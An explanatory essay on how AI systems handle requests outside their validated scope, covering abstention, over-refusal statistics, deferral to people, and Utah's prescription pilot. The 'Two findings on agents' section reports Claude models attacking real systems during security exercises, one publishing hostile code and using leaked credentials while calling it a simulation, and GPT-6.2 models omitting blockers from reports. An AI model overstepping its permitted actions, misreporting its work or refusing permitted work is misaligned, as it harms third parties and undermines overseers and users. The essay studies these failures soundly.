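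Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models fail to abstain because training rewards correct answers and gives them no reason to decline. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to also give the model a stated reward, between 0.2 and 0.8, for writing "I don't know". If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one nothing, a reward of 0.8 would make answering worthwhile only when the model had at least an 80% chance of being right. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that listed the situations in which to abstain. Without any further training, it raised abstention and did not cause many needless refusals, but it did not solve the problem.

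Current models do better on at least one kind of question, the kind that a given passage cannot answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on a task in which answers must come from the passage. Leading closed models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. Open-weight models answered 29% to 51%, and considerably fewer after training on the task.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is less encouraging. It gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain, and then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. A model that knew the subject should have abstained far more often after the change, but abstention rose by an average of only five percentage points. When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. How often a model abstained therefore reflected its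 general caution more than whether the correct answer was among the options.

One reason may be that a model needs two skills. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that the signal that best predicts wrong answers is not the one that identifies unanswerable questions, so a single confidence threshold cannot do both. Benchmarks also leave out a kind of question that matters to deployers. *EARS* (2026) points out that a request may be impossible only because of the particular system's limits, as when a patient asks a hospital's assistant for a test result it cannot access.

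### Predicting their own refusals

If models could predict which requests they would refuse, a deployer could send the doubtful ones to a person in advance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, each in several wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction.

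Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted refusal or compliance in 95.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 93.0%, GPT-5.2 in 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B in 80.0%. For most requests, prediction was easy because the model nearly always refused or nearly always complied. Where its behavior varied with the wording, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

Stated confidence was useful for one model, Sonnet 4.5. When it gave its highest confidence rating, which it did for 85% of requests, its predictions were right 98.3% of the time. Llama's were right only 76.3% of the time at that rating, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with full confidence. Gondil studied refusals of harmful requests, so the results do not show whether a bank's assistant could predict its answers to questions about anatomy. A correct prediction also does not mean that the refusal is right.

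### The decline of the medical disclaimer

Chatbots tell people that they are not doctors less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

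The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 81% of answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medication. The study also reports that disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not match its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, which puts the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

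How a study defines a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and left out advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers included advice to consult a professional. The advice was also more urgent when the symptoms were more serious. Advice to see a doctor today is probably more useful to a patient than a statement that the model is an AI.

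Disclaimer rates vary widely even between studies that define disclaimers similarly. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found hardly any in later versions of the same model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of back pain, found that ten newer models gave health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images, though it asked just five image questions. A deployer that needs a disclaimer on every answer should have ordinary software add it.

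### Refusing too much

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it should have fulfilled. Over-refusal often increases as a developer or deployer tightens the limits. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.84) between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but refused 16% to 22% of the harmless requests.

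Refusal rates differ enormously between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that were identical except for the protein, which was benign in one, borderline in another and potentially dangerous in the third. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since a third of the requests were benign, the model with the highest rate must have refused at least 84% of those. The researchers work for a company that had met such refusals in its own projects, but their comparison between models is sound because every model received the same requests.

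When Weidener and colleagues tried other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 points. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. Both findings suggest that a filter around the model caused these refusals.

Claude Fable 5 shows the same division between the model and its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses in the areas its usage policy covers. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with the launch safeguards in place, the weaker fallback model answered about 8% of the tasks in one independent index, and another tester saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A deployer that sees too many refusals needs to find out which part of the system produces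 them, because rewriting the system prompt will not change a filter.

### How much an instruction can carry

Suppose a bank's assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, 500 of them plainly off topic. At GPT-5's rates in OffTopicEval, the assistant would answer about eight of the off-topic questions and turn away about 90 customers with proper questions. At the rates for Qwen-3 30B without reasoning, it would answer about 90 off-topic questions and turn away nearly 1,500 customers with proper ones. When a breach does little harm, as here, instructing a good model is enough, and turning away customers with proper questions is the bigger concern.

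An instruction is much weaker against someone who keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 4.8% of the disguised questions. If attempts were independent, a person who made 15 would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. So if a single breach could injure a patient or expose an account, a check outside the model should back up the instruction, and an agent should not have access to tools it is forbidden to use.

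In cases between these, the deployer has to measure the failure rate. If it asks its assistant 300 forbidden questions and the assistant refuses them all, the true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a shop but not for a pharmacy. The deployer also has to repeat the test whenever the model or the system prompt changes, because in OffTopicEval a sentence that greatly improved one model's performance made another refuse almost half of the requests it should have answered.

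## What should an AI do at the edge of its validated scope?

When a bank's AI assistant gets a question its instructions don't cover, it has options besides answering or refusing. The table lists the options for any system given an untested case, roughly from least to most cautious.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | An error would be cheap and easy to undo | The user can't tell that the answer is untested |
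| Answer with a specific warning | The user can check the point in the warning | Users stop reading frequent warnings |
| Do only the validated part | The task divides cleanly | The user overlooks what is missing |
| Ask for missing facts | One fact would bring the case inside the scope | The user guesses or gives up |
| Abstain | The user has another source, and time to use it | The user has neither |
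| Defer (pass the case to a person or another system) | Someone competent is available in time | The case waits, or the person approves it unread |
| Bring the system to a safe stop | The system controls a machine or process that has a safe resting state | The stop causes harm |

A warning is specific if it states what nobody tested. A doctor can act on "We did not test this score on patients over 89", for example. A hospital can use only the validated part of the adult chest X-ray software by hiding its enlarged-heart warnings when the patient is a child, because those warnings are a separate output. A contract summary is harder to divide because a mistake about one clause can change the meaning of another.

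Questions to the user take time, so a system should ask only when the reply could change the result. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks about facts that matter, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. It also says that in Codex, its coding agent, the model can continue work that doesn't depend on the reply while it waits.

Unlike a program that drafts letters, a car on a highway cannot stop at any moment. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the car first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to slow to a stop. A car stopped in a traffic lane is still a hazard.

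Moving out of the lane can be worse than stopping in it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safe stop therefore has its own validated scope, and designers have to test it in the confusing situations that trigger it.

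### When an answer is worth the risk

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a machine should leave a character to a person. In its simplest form, his rule compares two costs:

```
answer if   p × cost of an error < cost of deferral

p < 5 / 100 = 5%
```

If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the system should answer only when *p*, the probability that the answer is wrong, is below 5%. Selective prediction applies the same rule by setting a confidence threshold, in this case 95%.

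The person who receives a deferred case also makes mistakes. If a deferral itself does 5 units of harm, a wrong answer does 100, and that person is wrong in 3% of deferred cases, the expected harm of deferring is 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8. The error rate above which the system should defer therefore rises from 5% to 8%. Delay can raise this threshold further. If the only specialist is away until Monday and waiting would do the patient 50 units of harm, the system should answer at any error rate below 50%.

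The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking agrees with Chow's rule that no answer is better than a wrong one, but without numbers it doesn't show how many right answers are worth giving up to prevent one wrong answer.

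Outside the validated scope, the rule has a more basic problem, because nobody has measured *p* there. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 2% of the questions its developer tested. On an untested kind of question it might do equally well, or it might be wrong 40% of the time. An engineer who puts the chance of the bad case at 20% gets an average error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6% and has the assistant defer. A colleague who puts it at 5% gets 3.9% and lets the assistant answer, and they have no test results to show which estimate is better.

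Testing can show whether the assistant's error rate on a new kind of question is low enough for it to answer. The model's own confidence is not enough, since it can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. If the assistant answers 59 questions of the new kind without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 5%. That much testing is practical for one kind of question, but if an error costs 10,000 instead of 100, the acceptable error rate falls to 0.05% and the developer needs about 6,000 tests without a mistake.

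### Strict scoping and judgment

One response to the missing probability is to forbid whatever nobody has tested. AWS's gateway similarly blocks every tool call that no rule permits. This *strict scoping* is predictable, and it requires whoever wants a wider scope to supply the evidence. Taken literally, however, it would stop a language model from answering almost anything, because few requests match a test question exactly. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, although a developer can do that before launch and record the decision.

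The alternative is to let the model judge the purpose of its instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". In one of its examples, an assistant for one television brand should answer a customer's question about a rival brand. But if a garden shop has told its assistant to answer only gardening questions, the assistant should decline an unrelated request.

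Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should "err on the side of helpfulness within the spirit of the prompt" and use judgment about the limits when a prompt from an operator (a business that deploys the model) doesn't address a case. In Anthropic's example, if the prompt is about customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can usually help because the operator would probably want it to.

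Both documents concern what the operator would want, not what the model can do reliably. A software company may well want its assistant to answer coding questions even if the company has never checked its answers. The two positions also agree when the operator has given explicit instructions. The assistants in OffTopicEval had lists of what to decline, so either position would require them to refuse those requests.

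#### A question after knee surgery

A patient asks the knee surgery assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner her surgeon prescribed. The company has not tested the assistant on questions about combining medicines. Under strict scoping, the assistant says it can't advise on this and passes her to a nurse. A model using its judgment would probably warn her that ibuprofen can increase the risk of bleeding and tell her to check with a pharmacist before taking it.

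Judgment works slightly better here, because the patient learns why she should wait. If the warning is wrong, she loses a few hours of pain relief. But if the model wrongly tells her the combination is safe, she could bleed seriously and would have no reason to call anyone. The company could therefore allow untested answers that urge caution and defer those that give permission. It would need to build a classifier to tell them apart, and test that too.

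Chest pain after knee surgery can mean a blood clot in the lung, so if she reports it, a bare refusal is the worst response. The constitution requires Claude to direct users to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. A strict system can do the same if its designers have written and tested a fixed message for emergencies.

#### A question to a bank

A man tells a bank's assistant that his father has died, and asks how to stop payments from his father's card. The assistant's instructions cover lost cards, fees and the app, but not deaths. A strict assistant would only transfer him to staff. A model using its judgment could also explain that banks usually freeze an account once they learn of a death, and that he will probably need the death certificate. A small mistake would do little damage before staff corrected it.

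Suppose the assistant also has a tool for blocking stolen cards. It shouldn't use the tool here, even though doing so might seem to be in the spirit of the instructions, because it can't confirm the death or the caller's identity, and a wrong block could leave a living man without money. The bank should let the model discuss topics the bank didn't foresee, but permit the tool only in situations the bank has tested. More generally, an AI should be held strictly to its validated scope for actions and advice that could do serious harm, but allowed to use judgment when giving information that is easy to correct.

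### Two findings on agents

A model has to recognize the edge of its scope to use good judgment there, and people can step in only if it reports what it found. Two findings from 2026 cast doubt on whether models do either.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The instructions also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. The exercises were running outside the conditions their designers had planned for, and only the model was in a position to notice.

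Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing hostile code on PyPI, where programmers share and download add-ons for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic then showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, and those copies were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system.

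Anthropic also restarted the run from intermediate points with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under Chow's example costs, a model would need to be over 95% sure that it was in a simulation before attacking, and the threshold for a real break-in should be far higher. Chow's rule offers no protection if the task biases the model's estimate of that probability. Anthropic had anticipated this danger, since it tells Claude in the constitution to be "especially careful in concluding that a situation is unreal".

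The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued.

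Newer models do better, though not reliably. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may overstate the danger.

External checks would have helped more than the model's own judgment did. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake.

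The second finding, which OpenAI disclosed in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that in two tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page headed "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests.

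Suppose an agent has to compare twelve monthly reports and finds only eleven. It should compare the eleven and say that one is missing, because otherwise the reader sees a finished comparison and has no reason to check it. The deployer can guard against an unreported gap with ordinary software that counts the files the agent opened.

### Handing the case to a person

Deferral has worked well in some medical studies. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses between the AI's opinion and the clinicians' in each new case, based on which had been more accurate at that AI score in past cases. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' work by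 about two thirds.

That was a calculation on old records. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a simpler division of labor on more than 100,000 women. Software sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. Compared with standard screening, this reduced readings by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%. Both studies used AI on the kind of images it was built for, so they support dividing familiar cases between software and doctors but provide little evidence on whether software recognizes unfamiliar ones.

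What the reviewer sees also affects accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi and colleagues had people check wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. They did best when they knew the model had deferred but did not see its guess. Hiding the guess seems wise in medicine too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

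#### When too many cases arrive

Reviewers have limited time. Suppose a system processes 100 cases an hour and one reviewer can handle ten. If the system defers 8% of its cases, the reviewer keeps up. If a new scanner raises the deferral rate to 12%, the queue grows by two cases an hour, and at the end of an eight-hour shift the newest case must wait more than an hour and a half. Longer waits raise the penalty for deferral, so Chow's rule perversely has the system answer more cases itself, just when its inputs have become less familiar. A deployer should instead plan to accept fewer cases or add staff.

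Tired reviewers may also stop paying attention. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their records software with each additional reminder in a visit (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*).

Deferrals can also arrive all at once, because the same event affects every copy of a system. On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived together that replies were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

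#### Drivers who take over late

A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some would have missed a ten-second deadline, although people probably respond faster to an emergency.

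Drivers also take time to regain control after they put their hands back on the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A system that defers only when it is about to fail leaves the driver too little time, so designers have to set the handover point well inside the validated scope, for example a kilometer before the mapped road ends.

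### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

If a limit exists because evidence is missing, a deployer can collect that evidence by running the system under supervision and removing the supervision in stages. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

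The AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah has a narrow scope on paper. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 190 and notes that the list excludes injectable drugs and drugs for pain and ADHD. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the trade publication TechTarget, but it may not start a new one or change a treatment.

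Most of these limits are easy for software to check. A patient confirms their identity and location, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes. A chatbot then asks about the patient's medical history and defers to a doctor if it finds a warning sign or is uncertain. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients the chatbot doesn't clear can get a free video visit, so the system can defer often at little cost to patients.

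The pilot began in January 2026 and was planned to last 12 months, in three phases. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. The second phase is riskier because a patient may already be taking the drug when the doctor finds a mistake, but it shows how the system performs when nobody corrects it in advance.

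Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics both report that doctors check the first 250 decisions in each class of drugs, rather than the first 250 patients overall. Across 192 drugs, 250 patients would average only 1.3 per drug, so the first phase could end with no cases for many drugs. Under the per-class rule, doctors would have to check 250 decisions even in a rarely used class before that class could move past the first phase.

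In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and disagreed with the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all cases. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Politico. That figure was not good evidence about renewals, because urgent care is a different task.

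A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error, since two doctors may differ over whether a patient needs a blood test first. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which gave them a reason to be lenient, and the state's AI office has begun an independent review. The sample is also small. If the 250 patients had made one request each, there would have been about 180 recommendations, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 86% to 94%. A rule requiring 95% agreement before doctors stop checking in advance would have kept the system in the first phase.

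Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Constantin (2026) describes the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That answers an objection to the first phase well, but the board could reasonably worry about the later phases.

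Another dispute is whether the system should have to see the health record kept by a patient's regular clinic. That record might contain a recent kidney test that the patient has forgotten and a pharmacy database doesn't hold. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this question and compares the system's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair standard for the average case, but a doctor who lacks the record may notice something odd and call the clinic.

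Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he hopes AI will eventually take over many other routine tasks, including ordering tests and analyzing results. Even perfect agreement with doctors on renewals would be little evidence that AI can handle those tasks, because a renewal continues a decision a doctor has already made, whereas a test result may call for a new one. Each added task would therefore need its own list of limits and a period in which doctors check every case.
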